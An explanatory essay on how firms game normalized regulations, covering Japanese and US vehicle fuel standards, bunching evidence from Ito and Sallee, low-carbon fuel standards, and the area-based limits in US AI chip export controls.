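# How normalized metrics in AI regulation get gamed, with evidence from vehicle footprint fuel standards

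## What a normalized rule is, and what counts as gaming it

Many regulations judge a product relative to its size. A government that wants cars to burn less fuel, or wants to keep the most capable computer chips out of certain countries, can set one limit for every product. Instead, it can divide the quantity it cares about by something else, or let the limit vary with a second feature such as weight or area. Economists call the resulting number a normalized metric. A firm can then comply by changing either the quantity the government cares about or the feature it is judged against.

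Fuel economy rules in the United States give larger cars easier targets, with size measured by footprint, roughly the rectangle between the four tires. In 2012, the targets fell from about 36 miles per gallon for small cars such as the Honda Fit, with a footprint of 40 square feet, toward 28 for cars larger than the Chrysler 300, which had a footprint of 53 square feet (Ito and Sallee, 2014, *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*). Each target feeds into an average over the maker's whole fleet, so a single car may miss its own target. Footprint has set the targets since model year 2011, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2022), which writes the standards.

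The chip case comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a US Commerce Department rule on selling AI chips to China and some other countries, which includes a limit on computing speed per square millimeter of silicon. A data center chip with 500 square millimeters of silicon avoids the control only if its speed score stays below 1,600, but if its circuits are spread over 700 square millimeters, the score can reach almost 2,240. The control-list entry containing these limits, 3A090, still covered advanced chips in November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary of the newest rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

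In a ratio, the numerator is the quantity on top, here computing speed, and the denominator is the quantity that divides it, here area. (Americans quote fuel economy in miles per gallon, which puts fuel on the bottom; gallons per mile puts it on top.) "Denominator" can also mean, more loosely, the unit a rule applies to, and this sense matters a good deal for AI. A limit on a chip's total speed isn't written as a ratio, but it applies per chip, so a buyer can get more computing speed by buying more chips.

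### Chips, packages and training compute

A chip starts as a pattern of tiny electrical switches, called transistors, on a round wafer of silicon. The factory cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies. A packaging plant then mounts one or more dies on a base with electrical contacts, often alongside stacks of memory, and the finished unit is called a package. People use "chip" for both the die and the package, so a rule that counts per chip is ambiguous. The two can also score differently, according to CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Each die in a multi-die package scores lower than the whole package, while the bare die in a single-die package may score higher than the finished product because manufacturers often reduce performance during testing and packaging.

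The score is total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, as does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Shorter numbers are easier to process, so without the multiplication a designer could change the score by quoting a different number length. If a chip's score differs between lengths, the highest one counts.

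A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. An AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, and training means running data through the model and nudging those numbers until its output improves. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used in training.

A limit on the speed of each chip does not by itself limit training compute, because a developer can use more chips. A hypothetical cluster of 1,000 chips, each performing a thousand trillion FLOP per second, would perform about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days at full speed. A cluster of 2,000 chips at half the speed would in theory perform the same number in the same time. In practice, the chips have to exchange results constantly, and slow links between them or slow memory keep the actual total below this peak. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it added the limit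 per square millimeter because buyers could otherwise purchase a larger number of smaller chips that, combined, matched the restricted ones.

### Four kinds of rule

The simplest rule is a cap on a total. Under the 2023 chip rule, a data center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a license for the listed countries, whatever its area.

A cap on a ratio limits one quantity per unit of another. Before the US adopted footprint standards, it required 27.5 miles per gallon from makers of small and large cars alike. This was also a cap on a ratio, because a minimum number of miles per gallon is a maximum number of gallons per mile.

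An attribute-based standard sets a required level that depends on a second feature, the attribute. The footprint targets and US refrigerator standards are both examples. Ito and Sallee note that a refrigerator's minimum efficiency depends on its fresh and frozen food capacity, its door type, the position of its freezer and whether it dispenses ice through the door.

Last, a size threshold determines who has to comply. The Clean Air Act and the Affordable Care Act both exempt some small firms. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets a similar threshold for computing power, requiring a license to send advanced chips to a data center that will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in China or in other places on the US arms-embargo list.

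Firms do not always change their size in response to a regulatory threshold. Ito and Sallee cite Sneeringer and Key, who found that farms scaled down their livestock operations to stay under a size limit and face milder federal rules. They also cite Becker and Henderson, who found that firms moved to counties outside the Clean Air Act's restrictions but found no evidence that firms had manipulated their size.

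A hypothetical machine shows how the four kinds differ. It weighs 10 tonnes and burns 120 liters of fuel a day, and the regulator wants less fuel burned. The maker has three options. It can fit a better engine, which cuts fuel use to 100 liters a day. It can bolt on 3 tonnes of steel, which raises fuel use to 124 liters. Or it can sell, in place of each machine, two half-size ones that together burn 120 liters.

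| What the maker does | Fuel and weight of each machine | Cap on a total: 100 liters | Cap on a ratio: 10 liters per tonne | Attribute-based: 20 liters plus 8 per tonne | Size threshold: 100 liters, but only from 10 tonnes up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 120 liters, 10 tonnes | Fails | Fails (12) | Fails (limit 100) | Fails |
| Better engine | 100 liters, 10 tonnes | Passes | Passes (10) | Passes (limit 100) | Passes |
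| Extra steel | 124 liters, 13 tonnes | Fails | Passes (9.5) | Passes (limit 124) | Fails |
| Two half-size machines | 60 liters, 5 tonnes | Passes | Fails (12) | Passes (limit 60) | Exempt |

The better engine meets the ratio cap by cutting fuel use, the numerator. The added steel meets it by raising weight, the denominator, and the machine then burns more fuel than it did before the rule existed. Splitting the machine doesn't change the ratio, since fuel and weight fall together, but it lets the maker meet a cap on the total and stay under the size threshold. Only the engine passes all four rules, which is one argument for combining them. The 2023 chip rule combines them. A data center chip needs a regular license if its TPP reaches 4,800, or if its TPP reaches 1,600 and its speed per square millimeter is also high.

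### Why regulators normalize

Regulators have several reasons to avoid a flat cap on the total, even if normalizing opens a second way to comply.

One reason to normalize a limit is fairness. A small product may easily meet a flat limit that a large one cannot, and the burden then falls on whoever makes or buys large products.

Another reason to normalize a rule is cost. Ito and Sallee compare two cars from the 2012 model year, a Volkswagen Jetta and a larger Honda Accord. Under one flat standard, the Accord has to improve far more than the Jetta, so its last bit of improvement costs much more. Under a target that varies with size, both cars need roughly the same improvement, and the cost of the last bit is closer between them. This matters because a given fuel saving costs society least when the last gallon saved costs about the same everywhere.

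This second argument is weaker if firms can trade. A maker of efficient cars can then sell its surplus compliance to a maker of less efficient ones, which evens out the costs without any reference to size. US carmakers have been able to do this since 2012. Where firms cannot trade, adjusting the target for size evens out some of the costs, but only as far as size predicts the cost of complying. Politics also plays a part, since an easier target for large vehicles favors the people who make and buy them.

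Regulators normalize chip speed mainly to sort chips. After the first US controls in 2022, officials wanted to catch data center chips that fell below the original speed limit. Lowering the limit to a TPP of 1,600 would have caught them, but on its own it would also have caught discontinued data center chips and consumer gaming chips, as CSET explains, and the government wanted to control neither. Speed per unit of area helped separate the groups, because newer designs and manufacturing processes generally fit more operations into a smaller space. The ratio is a proxy for how advanced a chip is. Officials can't tell from a chip what its buyer will train on it, so the rule has to rely on features they can check.

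### What counts as gaming

Gaming is lawful compliance that changes the measured number while doing little for the rule's purpose, or working against it. The extra steel in the table and the two half-size machines are both examples. Calling something gaming does not imply dishonesty. Gaming is easy to confuse with three other things.

A maker who reports 100 liters when the machine burns 120 has committed fraud. The chip controls have produced clear examples of lawful workarounds. The 2022 rule limited interconnect speed, the rate at which chips pass data to each other. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, built versions for the Chinese market around that limit, and CSET describes the designs as legal. But a customer who gives false specifications to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs, is evading the controls. Foundries lack the technology to check incoming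 design files against the performance limits and mostly rely on what customers tell them.

The second is the improvement the rule was meant to bring about. Telling the two apart requires a view of the rule's purpose, and people can disagree about that. The US government's stated aim was to limit China's ability to train large AI models with military uses, and measured against that aim, Nvidia's redesign was gaming. The Bureau of Industry and Security judged that some chips outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", and it dropped the interconnect limit. If the government had only wanted slower links between chips, the redesign would have achieved the rule's purpose. A single product can also combine gaming with real improvement. When Japan began subsidizing efficient cars in 2009, it set easier thresholds for heavier models, and many cars qualified by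 becoming both more fuel-efficient and heavier.

The third, a change that would have happened anyway, is the hardest to rule out. Light trucks, which include most sport utility vehicles, rose from 50% of new US passenger vehicles in 2010 to 68% by about 2018. The 2018 Ford Explorer was 4.9 inches longer and 5.2 inches wider than the 2008 model. Carmakers attribute this growth to buyer demand. In an article on the website of the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago, Koichiro Ito raised the possibility that footprint targets had rewarded larger cars. Sales figures alone cannot show which explanation is right, because vehicles would get bigger under both.

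Ito and Sallee studied Japan, where the targets fall in steps as weight rises. Japanese models cluster just above the weights where the target drops. Buyers may like heavier cars, but that cannot fully explain the clustering, because they have no reason to prefer a car just above a regulatory threshold. A smooth curve like the American one has no such thresholds, so gaming is harder to detect even where the incentive is just as strong.

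In *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), the US regulator, NHTSA, blames "regulatory distortions" in earlier rules for design decisions that matched neither market demand nor the needs of families. This is weak evidence of gaming, because the agency was justifying a large cut in the standards, from a projected average of 50.4 miles per gallon to 34.9 by model year 2031, according to CBS News' *Trump administration rolls back Biden-era fuel economy standards* (2026). Also, even without gaming, a strict rule can push firms toward cars that buyers dislike.

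Gaming is one way a measure becomes unreliable under pressure, a general pattern known as Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, a British economist then at the Bank of England, proposed it at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. *A Select Bibliography of Published Research by the Reserve Bank of Australia* lists the paper, "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience", in a 1976 volume. As Goodhart (2006) words the law, a pattern in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". High speed per square millimeter distinguished advanced chips in 2023, when designers had no regulatory reason to spread their circuits over more silicon, but the export rule gave them a reason to do so.

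Goodhart's law was about central banks, which had picked measures of the money supply as targets because those measures had moved predictably with the rest of the economy. The relationships then broke down. In a first-person account reposted as *Goodhart's Law* (2018), Goodhart calls the law a humorous, throwaway line. He concedes that some breakdown was likely anyway, given the oil shock and the surge in inflation of 1973 and 1974, but he was struck that the relationships failed worst for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets.

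## Why a rule that divides by size rewards size

Goodhart's law predicts that a regulated measure will become unreliable, but not in which direction or by how much. For rules that vary with size, simple algebra gives both by showing how many dollars a firm gains from making its product one unit larger.

### What an extra square foot is worth

Ito and Sallee write the requirement as

e ≥ σ(a) + κ

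Here e is the feature the regulator wants more of, such as miles per gallon, and a is the attribute, such as footprint. The function σ(a) describes how the requirement changes with the attribute, and the constant κ raises or lowers the requirement for everyone. The attribute slope, σ′(a), is the change in required miles per gallon for each extra square foot. American targets fall as cars get larger, so their slope is negative. A flat standard has a slope of zero.

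Buyers value both features, and more of either costs more to produce. Ito and Sallee assume perfect competition, so a car's price equals what it costs to make, and the market settles on the design with the greatest value to the buyer, V(a, e), minus production cost, C(a, e), among those that meet the requirement. To solve a problem like this, economists put a price on the requirement itself. This is the shadow price, λ: what it would be worth to have the requirement loosened by one unit. The chosen design then maximizes

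V(a, e) − C(a, e) + λ[e − σ(a) − κ]

At the best design, a small change in either feature gains nothing. Setting the effect of a small change in e to zero, and then doing the same for a, gives two conditions:

marginal cost of e − marginal value of e = λ

marginal cost of a − marginal value of a = −λσ′(a)

Without a rule, both right-hand sides would be zero, because makers would add fuel economy and size until the last unit cost what buyers would pay for it. With the rule, makers increase fuel economy until the last mile per gallon costs λ more than buyers think it is worth, as they would if the government paid them λ for each mile per gallon. When the slope is negative, they also increase size, as if the government paid them λ times the steepness of the slope for each square foot. This second payment is the implicit subsidy. If larger cars faced tougher targets instead, the rule would act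 as a tax on size.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that loosening the target by one mile per gallon is worth $200 per car to the maker, and that the target falls by half a mile per gallon for each extra square foot. An extra square foot is then worth 0.5 × $200 = $100 to the maker. Suppose also that widening a car by a square foot costs $300, and buyers will pay only $220 more for the wider car. Without the rule, the maker would lose $80 by widening the car, so it leaves the car as it is. With the rule, the maker gains $20, so it widens the car even though the extra width costs more than buyers will pay for it.

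These numbers are close to real ones. Ito and Sallee estimate a shadow price of about $258 per mile per gallon per car in Japan, though they don't emphasize the figure because their method ignores imperfect competition. The American fuel economy target for 2012 cars fell by roughly half a mile per gallon for each additional square foot of footprint.

The reward for size depends on both λ and the slope, so it can grow while the slope stays the same. Tightening the standard raises λ. A fall in gasoline prices also raises it, because buyers then care less about fuel economy and makers find it harder to sell.

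### What the distortion costs

Only part of that $100 is a loss to society. The loss is the gap between what the extra size costs and what buyers think it is worth. The gap is close to zero for the first sliver of added size, because the maker was nearly indifferent about adding it anyway, and reaches the full $100 only for the last. On average it is half the subsidy. Economists call the resulting loss a Harberger triangle, and its area is approximately

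½ × (extra size per dollar of subsidy) × (λσ′)²

If makers add one square foot for every $50 of subsidy per square foot, a $100 subsidy makes cars 2 square feet larger and wastes ½ × 2 × $100 = $100 per car. Doubling the slope raises the subsidy to $200, the added size to 4 square feet, and the waste to $400. So the loss grows with the square of the subsidy, and a regulator who halves the slope removes three quarters of the loss. The loss also depends on how easily makers can change the attribute, and is zero if they can't change it at all.

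The triangle leaves out any effect of size on fuel economy, as well as its effect on the target. Under a fixed schedule, if cars grow by an average of 2 square feet, the fleet's average target is one mile per gallon lower than the regulator planned. The regulator can raise κ to make up for this, but has to guess in advance how much the cars will grow.

### When a slope is worth having

Regulators accept this loss because a flat standard is far harder for some products to meet than for others. Ito and Sallee's four propositions describe when that difference justifies the loss.

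If firms can trade compliance credits, the best slope is zero (Proposition 1). Trading already makes the cost of the last mile per gallon equal across carmakers, because each one improves its cars until that cost matches the market price of a credit. The regulator only has to choose κ so that the credit price equals φ, the benefit to society of one more mile per gallon. Size needs no separate tax or subsidy, even if larger cars are harder to make efficient. Adding a slope would subsidize size for every car, including those that already beat their targets, because any slack can be sold as credits. In this model, the American footprint slope has had no efficiency justification since carmakers began trading in 2012.

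Proposition 2 covers a government that cannot choose the best policy because the reward for fuel economy is stuck at the wrong level. Varying the target with size can then help. If the reward is too low, the regulator would want to discourage size, so larger cars should probably face tougher targets. Real fuel economy rules give larger cars easier targets, so Ito and Sallee doubt that governments adopted size-based targets to make up for weak standards.

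In Proposition 3 the slope is stuck, perhaps for political reasons, and the regulator can choose only how hard to push. The best reward for fuel economy is then

φ ÷ [1 − slope × (extra size ÷ extra fuel economy)]

where the last ratio compares how much makers change each feature when the reward rises. Take a slope of −0.5 and suppose makers add 0.4 square feet for every mile per gallon they add. The denominator is 1.2, so if a mile per gallon is worth $240 to society, the regulator should reward it at only $200. Each extra mile per gallon brings some wasted size with it, and the regulator has to count that waste as part of the price. If makers responded only by changing size, the best reward would be zero.

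Without trading, some slope is justified unless size is unrelated to the cost of complying (Proposition 4). The best slope is steeper when size predicts that cost well, and flatter when makers can easily change size. Even the best slope leaves compliance costs somewhat uneven, because removing the last differences would cost more by distorting cars than it would save. In Ito and Sallee's simulation of Japanese cars, a weight-based standard without trading cost a little over half as much as a flat one without trading, but at least two and a half times as much as a flat one with trading.

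Regulators in Japan and the United States instead set their slopes by fitting a line through the size and fuel economy of existing cars. Ito and Sallee show that this would be the best method if the cost of complying rose with the square of the improvement and each car's size were fixed. Carmakers can change the size, so the fitted line is too steep.

### Caps on a ratio

A cap on a ratio works the same way. Write it as N/D ≤ r, where N is the numerator, D the denominator and r the limit. Multiplying both sides by D gives N ≤ rD, so a firm with profit π(N, D) maximizes

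π(N, D) + λ(rD − N)

Again, at the best choice a small change in N or D gains nothing, which gives

marginal profit from N = λ

marginal profit from D = −λr

The rule acts like a tax of λ on each unit of N and a subsidy of λr on each unit of D. The firm stops adding N while another unit would still bring in λ of profit, and it keeps adding D until another unit would lose λr. An attribute-based standard that allows r units of N for each unit of D, with no fixed allowance, would give the firm the same incentives.

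The hypothetical machine weighs 10 tonnes and burns 120 liters a day under a cap of 10 liters per tonne. If λ is $100 per liter, each added tonne earns the maker an implicit $1,000 by raising the allowance 10 liters. Adding 3 tonnes of steel therefore earns $3,000, less $400 of implicit tax on the 4 extra liters the heavier machine burns, so the steel pays for itself if it costs less than $2,600. Under the attribute-based rule, which allows 20 liters plus 8 per tonne, the same steel is worth $2,000 after the implicit tax, because each added tonne raises the allowance by only 8 liters.

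Padding works whenever each added unit of size increases the numerator, N, by less than the cap allows. A tonne of steel adds about 1.3 liters, while the cap allows 10. The most effective padding counts fully toward the denominator and adds almost nothing to N.

### Rates can fall while totals rise

A cap on a rate can increase the total that the regulator wants to reduce. Holland, Hughes and Knittel (2009) showed this for low-carbon fuel standards, which limit the carbon emitted per unit of energy in fuel.

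A unit of fuel that emits β adds β to the numerator and one to the denominator. The producer therefore pays an implicit tax of λβ and receives a subsidy of λr, for a net tax of λ(β − r). The rule taxes fuels dirtier than the standard and subsidizes cleaner ones, even though the cleaner ones also emit carbon.

Suppose gasoline emits 100 kilograms of carbon dioxide per unit of energy, ethanol emits 60, and the standard requires an average of 90. At a shadow price of 10 cents per kilogram, the standard in effect taxes gasoline $1 per unit and subsidizes ethanol $3 per unit. These numbers and the responses below are invented.

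| | Gasoline | Ethanol | Total energy | Total emissions | Emissions per unit of energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the standard | 100 units | 10 units | 110 units | 10,600 kg | 96.4 kg |
| After the standard | 96 units | 32 units | 128 units | 11,520 kg | 90 kg |

Producers comply and the average emissions rate falls, but total emissions rise by almost 9%. This can happen because ethanol output responds to price more readily than gasoline output does, or because the standard is lax. A limit close to gasoline's own rate gives gasoline a small tax and ethanol a large subsidy, so ethanol grows by more than gasoline shrinks. In either case total energy must rise, because total emissions are the emissions rate multiplied by total energy, and the rate has fallen.

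When Holland and colleagues calibrated their model to American fuel markets, a national standard was unlikely to raise emissions, and for one set of parameters a 10% cut in carbon intensity reduced them by 45%. The bigger problem was cost, since that 10% cut cost between $307 and $2,272 per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided, while an efficient policy that achieved the same emissions reduction cost between $60 and $868. Part of the difference arises because driving less reduces emissions but does not help a fuel producer meet the standard.

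Holland and colleagues give two ways to remove the subsidy. A regulator can divide by something firms can no longer change, such as their energy output in a past year, so that the rule works as a cap on total emissions. Or the government can add a fuel tax that cancels the subsidy. In the example, if carbon does 10 cents of harm per kilogram, a $9 tax on every unit of energy brings the total charge to $10 for gasoline and $6 for ethanol, equal to the harm each one does.

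The same incentive exists outside environmental policy. The No Child Left Behind Act required a certain share of American students to pass standardized tests, so a school could raise its pass rate by having fewer weak students take them. Holland and colleagues cite Figlio and Getzler, who found that after Florida introduced its test, schools reclassified more low-performing students as disabled, which exempted them. Fiske and Ladd observed that pass rates on South Africa's school-leaving exam rose after 1997 while the number of students who passed fell slightly.

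Helfand (1988), in *The Effects on Production and Profits of Different Forms of Pollution Control*, compared five forms of pollution standard, each set so that a firm emits the same amount. A direct limit on emissions leaves the firm with the highest profit, because it can cut pollution in whatever way is cheapest. Limits on emissions per unit of output or input, which Helfand calls "dilution" standards, lead to more production and less profit than a direct limit. A cap on output reduces production the most.

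Helfand notes that Environmental Protection Agency staff had already worried that a limit on pollution per unit of water would lead factories to use more water without cleaning anything up. Holland and colleagues point out that Helfand's *Standards versus Standards* (1991) found that a limit on pollution per unit of output could even increase pollution.

Helfand argues that dilution standards are common, even though they cost firms profit, because other groups also influence which rules are adopted. A labor union, for example, would rather have a rule that keeps production up than one that keeps profits up.

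How much such a rule distorts behavior depends on how easily the denominator can change. If people would use the same amount of energy at any price, a low-carbon fuel standard can be fully efficient, because producers can change only the mix of fuels. Helfand cites Harford and Karp, who held output fixed and found that a limit per unit of output was the most efficient form of standard.

### Arguments for dividing by size anyway

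Ito and Sallee's model leaves out several things that could justify a slope even where firms can trade credits.

The most obvious reason for sloped targets is distributional, since a slope favors the makers of large cars. According to Ito and Sallee, some people argue that the United States chose footprint targets to favor Detroit over its Asian rivals, and that Europe chose weight-based targets to favor German carmakers. *Bad policy ideas that refuse to die*, a blog post from the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, calls the claim about Detroit mistaken. Whatever the motive, sharing the burden this way encourages wasteful increases in size.

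Advocates of attribute basing also say that it promotes new technology. Under a flat standard, a carmaker can comply by selling smaller cars. Under a sloped standard, smaller cars face tougher targets, so the maker has to fit better engines instead, and other firms may learn from its engineering. That would be a benefit, but the slope gives up the fuel savings from smaller cars. Ito and Sallee suggest that subsidizing the technology directly may be more efficient.

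Ito and Sallee's model assumes perfect competition, and dropping that assumption could strengthen or weaken the case for subsidizing size. Carmakers are thought to earn higher margins on heavier vehicles, which might mean that they charge too much for them and sell too few. A subsidy for size would then help correct this. But the high margins may result from fuel economy rules, and the right subsidy would differ from one vehicle model to another. They know of no rule that regulators designed for this purpose. The case for such a subsidy is stronger for ratios in some other industries. Kellogg (2019), in *Output and Attribute-Based Carbon Regulation Under Uncertainty*, cites work showing that where producers have market power, or where customers can switch to an unregulated substitute, the subsidy to output can offset these problems, and a rate limit can work better than a flat one.

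The model also assumes that harm depends only on e. That's false for cars, because the harm comes from gallons burned, which also depend on how far people drive. Heavier vehicles tend to last longer and burn more fuel over their lives. This could justify a weight-based rule, but the rule would have to be stricter per gallon for heavier vehicles, and no existing policy works that way.

A fuel economy standard caps a ratio, fuel used per mile, so it also rewards driving by making each mile cheaper. Kellogg estimates that a well-chosen ceiling on a vehicle's lifetime gasoline use would bring a net benefit of about $32 per vehicle, compared with $25 for the best fuel economy standard.

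Sometimes the regulator can't measure the harm, but the attribute carries information about it. Ito and Sallee mention this possibility without modeling it. It is the best defense of dividing a chip's speed by its area, since officials were using the ratio to tell advanced chips from older ones. Even so, a cap on speed per square millimeter still subsidizes each square millimeter of silicon by λr.

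Kellogg makes the most careful case for a slope. A regulator sets fuel economy standards years ahead, without knowing what buyers will want. If incomes rise and people want larger cars, a flat standard becomes much more expensive to meet than the regulator intended, while a sloped one loosens automatically. Kellogg proves that when the demand for size is uncertain, some slope is better than none. When the slope is very gentle, the benefit of this flexibility is proportional to the slope and the waste from rewarding size is proportional to its square, so the benefit is larger. If only the price of gasoline is uncertain, the best slope is zero.

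This justifies only a small footprint slope for American cars. Kellogg's best slope is 18% of the actual one, even though he chose inputs that favored attribute basing. A standard with that slope is worth about $33 per vehicle, the same to the nearest dollar as a flat standard, while a tax on emissions would be worth $68. Electricity is different because demand for power is much harder to forecast and emissions move closely with it. The best rule there depends heavily on output, and a plain limit on carbon per unit of electricity may beat a fixed cap.

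### Steps instead of slopes

So far the target has changed smoothly with size, but some schedules fall in steps, and each drop is called a notch. Suppose a target stays level for 2 square feet and then drops by one mile per gallon. At the earlier shadow price of $200, added size is worth $200 if it crosses the edge of the step and nothing otherwise.

A maker whose car is just short of the edge will enlarge it just enough to reach the edge. Makers have no reason to change a car that is already past the edge, or one so far short that $200 won't cover the cost of getting there. The loss still grows with the square of the reward, as it does with a smooth slope, but the cars that the rule has made larger all end up exactly at an edge, where researchers can count them.

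## Weight-based fuel standards in Japan and Europe

Japan's fuel economy standard had steps of this kind, based on weight. Under the targets for 2010, a gasoline car weighing 1,515 kilograms had to travel 13 kilometers per liter, or about 31 miles per gallon, according to DieselNet's *Japan*, a reference page on the country's standards. A car one kilogram heavier needed only 10.5 kilometers per liter, about 25 miles per gallon. The target didn't drop again for another 250 kilograms.

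Japanese officials set the targets by the top-runner method. They divide cars into weight classes and base each class's target on the fuel economy of the most efficient car on sale in it. By a set year, each maker must meet the sales-weighted average of its cars' targets, and makers cannot trade credits. The fine for missing the standard is only 1 million yen per company, about $10,000. Konishi and Managi write in *Do Regulatory Loopholes Distort Technical Change?* that carmakers still take the standard very seriously. Carmakers met the 2010 targets by 2005 and the 2015 targets by 2012, perhaps because they feared bad publicity and unfavorable treatment in government purchasing.

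### Counting cars at the thresholds

Ito and Sallee used government records of every new vehicle on sale in Japan from 2001 to 2013. The records list each version of a model separately, so a manual Honda Civic and an automatic one are two entries. Each year has between 1,100 and 1,700 entries. If makers add weight to reach a threshold, entries should pile up there, which economists call bunching. To measure bunching, Ito and Sallee estimated how many entries would have been at each threshold without the step in the rule.

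They sorted the entries into 10-kilogram bins and fitted a smooth curve through the counts, leaving out the bins at the thresholds. The curve's height at a threshold gives a first estimate of how many entries would be there without the rule's incentive. This estimate is too low because the extra cars at the threshold came from other bins, which lowered the counts used to fit the curve. So they raised the curve until it contained as many cars as the real data, assuming that the extra cars had all been lighter, since the rule rewards only added weight, and that none had moved up by more than one step. Raising the curve changes the estimated excess, which changes how far the curve has to rise, so they repeated the calculation until the estimates stopped changing.

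The records round weight to 10 kilograms, so the 1,516-kilogram threshold appears in the data at 1,520. The curve predicts about 104 entries at that weight for 2001 to 2008. The actual number was about 389, which is 3.75 times as many and an excess of 285.

The same curve gives the added weight. In each bin below the threshold, the curve exceeds the real count by the number of cars that moved from that bin up to the threshold. At the 1,520-kilogram threshold, these cars gained an average of 115 kilograms. A simpler version of the method, which assumes that the cars came evenly from the whole step, gives 125 kilograms, so the result does not depend much on which bins the cars are assumed to have come from.

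Ito and Sallee's estimates for ordinary cars from 2001 to 2008 are:

| Threshold (kg) | Target just below and above (km per liter) | Excess entries | Actual entries ÷ expected | Average added weight (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 830 | 18.8, 17.9 | 16 | 2.1 | 52 |
| 1,020 | 17.9, 16.0 | 87 | 2.4 | 104 |
| 1,270 | 16.0, 13.0 | 163 | 2.5 | 147 |
| 1,520 | 13.0, 10.5 | 285 | 3.75 | 115 |
| 1,770 | 10.5, 8.9 | 144 | 3.5 | 129 |
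| 2,020 | 8.9, 7.8 | 127 | 8.5 | 121 |
| 2,270 | 7.8, 6.4 | 16 | 2.5 | 138 |

At 2,020 kilograms, a moderate cluster of entries produces a ratio of 8.5 because the curve predicts only about 17 there. The largest cluster was at 1,520 kilograms.

The best evidence that the rule caused the bunching is that the bunching moved when the thresholds did. The government adopted new targets for 2015, with narrower steps and thresholds at different weights. In the data for 2009 to 2013, the cluster at 1,520 kilograms is gone and there are new ones at 1,540 and 1,660, where the count is 4.1 times the expected number. Buyers' tastes or engineering convenience would not explain this shift.

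Ito and Sallee conclude that makers added weight to about 10% of vehicles, by an average of 110 kilograms, or roughly a tenth of a car's weight. The shares here count entries rather than cars sold, because the sales data don't distinguish between versions of a model. The 10% fits the older standard better than the newer one. For 2001 to 2008, the excess at all the thresholds adds up to about 1,040 of 10,500 entries, including kei-cars, a Japanese class of very small cars with engines under 0.66 liters. For 2009 to 2013, the total is about 420 of 7,200, or 6%, with about 60 kilograms added to each. Part of the fall in added weight comes from the method, because it cannot detect a move of more than one step and the new steps were only about half as wide.

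Extra weight protects the people inside a car but endangers everyone else on the road. Ito and Sallee calculated the cost of this danger using an estimate that 1,000 extra pounds raises the chance that a vehicle is involved in a death during its lifetime by 0.09 percentage points. Multiplying this by the 110 kilograms of added weight and by $9.3 million, a Japanese estimate of the value of preventing one death, gives about $2,026 for each altered car. If 10% of the 5 million cars sold each year are altered, the cost is about $1 billion a year, or roughly 100 additional deaths over the lives of each year's cars. Japan has about 6,000 traffic deaths a year.

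Ito and Sallee say the $1 billion is a rough figure. It assumes that altered versions sell as well as the others. In another draft, they put the cost at $1,525 per altered car and $686 million a year. The same formula applied to the 2009–2013 estimates gives about a third of the $1 billion. The 10% and the 110 kilograms are firmer, since both remained in the version of the study published in 2018, according to High's University of Chicago summary, *Size-based standards incentivize automakers to increase size of cars, study finds* (2018).

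### What the bunching misses

The method assumes that the steps don't affect cars away from a threshold. Its result therefore compares the stepped standard with a flat one that puts the same pressure on fuel economy, not with having no standard. A flat standard might itself have led makers to build lighter cars, and bunching can't show how much lighter.

Bunching explains little of the growth in the weight of Japanese cars. The average entry gained 149 kilograms between 2001 and 2008, rising from 1,241 to 1,390. Adding 110 kilograms to a tenth of the entries raises the average by only 11. Buyers' tastes or changes in the range of models on sale may account for the rest.

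The method also cannot measure the technical improvements that makers did not make because adding weight was easier. Konishi and Managi looked for these missed improvements in domestic passenger cars launched between 2004 and 2012, excluding hybrids, diesels and electric cars. When the government narrowed the weight classes, some cars were on steep parts of the new schedule, where the target fell quickly with weight, and others were on flatter parts. Konishi and Managi compared the two groups before and after the change, and used cars whose new targets were easy to meet as a further control. They also controlled for weight and engine power, so that a car would not appear less advanced just because it was heavier.

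Konishi and Managi find that a one-unit increase in their measure of steepness raised vehicle weight by 12 percentage points and cut the improvement in fuel economy technology by 13 to 19 percentage points. They estimate that Japanese cars could have improved their fuel economy by about 60% over those eight years if weight and other features had stayed the same, so 19 points is about a third of the possible gain. Ito and Sallee's cost estimates leave out this lost progress. If Konishi and Managi are right, carmakers that could loosen their target by adding weight put less effort into engines, and the effects may last long after the added weight is removed.

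### The staircase subsidy of 2009

Fleet averages make it hard to see what a maker would pay to change one car, because one model can offset another's shortfall. In 2009, the Japanese government introduced a subsidy that applied to each model separately. By Ito and Sallee's account, buyers received $1,000, or $700 for a kei-car, if the model already met its 2015 target. Cars that beat the target by 10% or 20% also qualified for lower registration fees. The fuel economy target falls in steps as weight rises, so a car that missed it could qualify through better fuel economy, more weight, or some of each. Ito and Sallee call this a double notch.

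The study matched 675 models on sale in both 2008 and 2012. Models that gained the subsidy mostly ended up just above the staircase, and models that started close to it were more likely to get there. Most ordinary cars gained both fuel economy and weight. Kei-cars, which are so light that the staircase is almost flat for them, mostly gained fuel economy and lost a little weight. The theory predicts this difference, but it may also reflect kei-car buyers caring more about fuel. Models that did not gain the subsidy changed much less.

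The choices that makers made reveal what each change cost them. Ito and Sallee assume that each car's 2008 design was the best one for its buyers, and that the cost of departing from it is

L = αΔa² + βΔe² + γΔaΔe

where Δa is the change in weight, Δe is the change in fuel use, and α, β and γ are numbers to estimate. A maker changes a car if the cheapest route to the staircase costs less than the subsidy is worth. The distance that makers were willing to move their cars therefore shows how costly change is overall, and the direction in which they moved shows how costly weight is relative to fuel economy.

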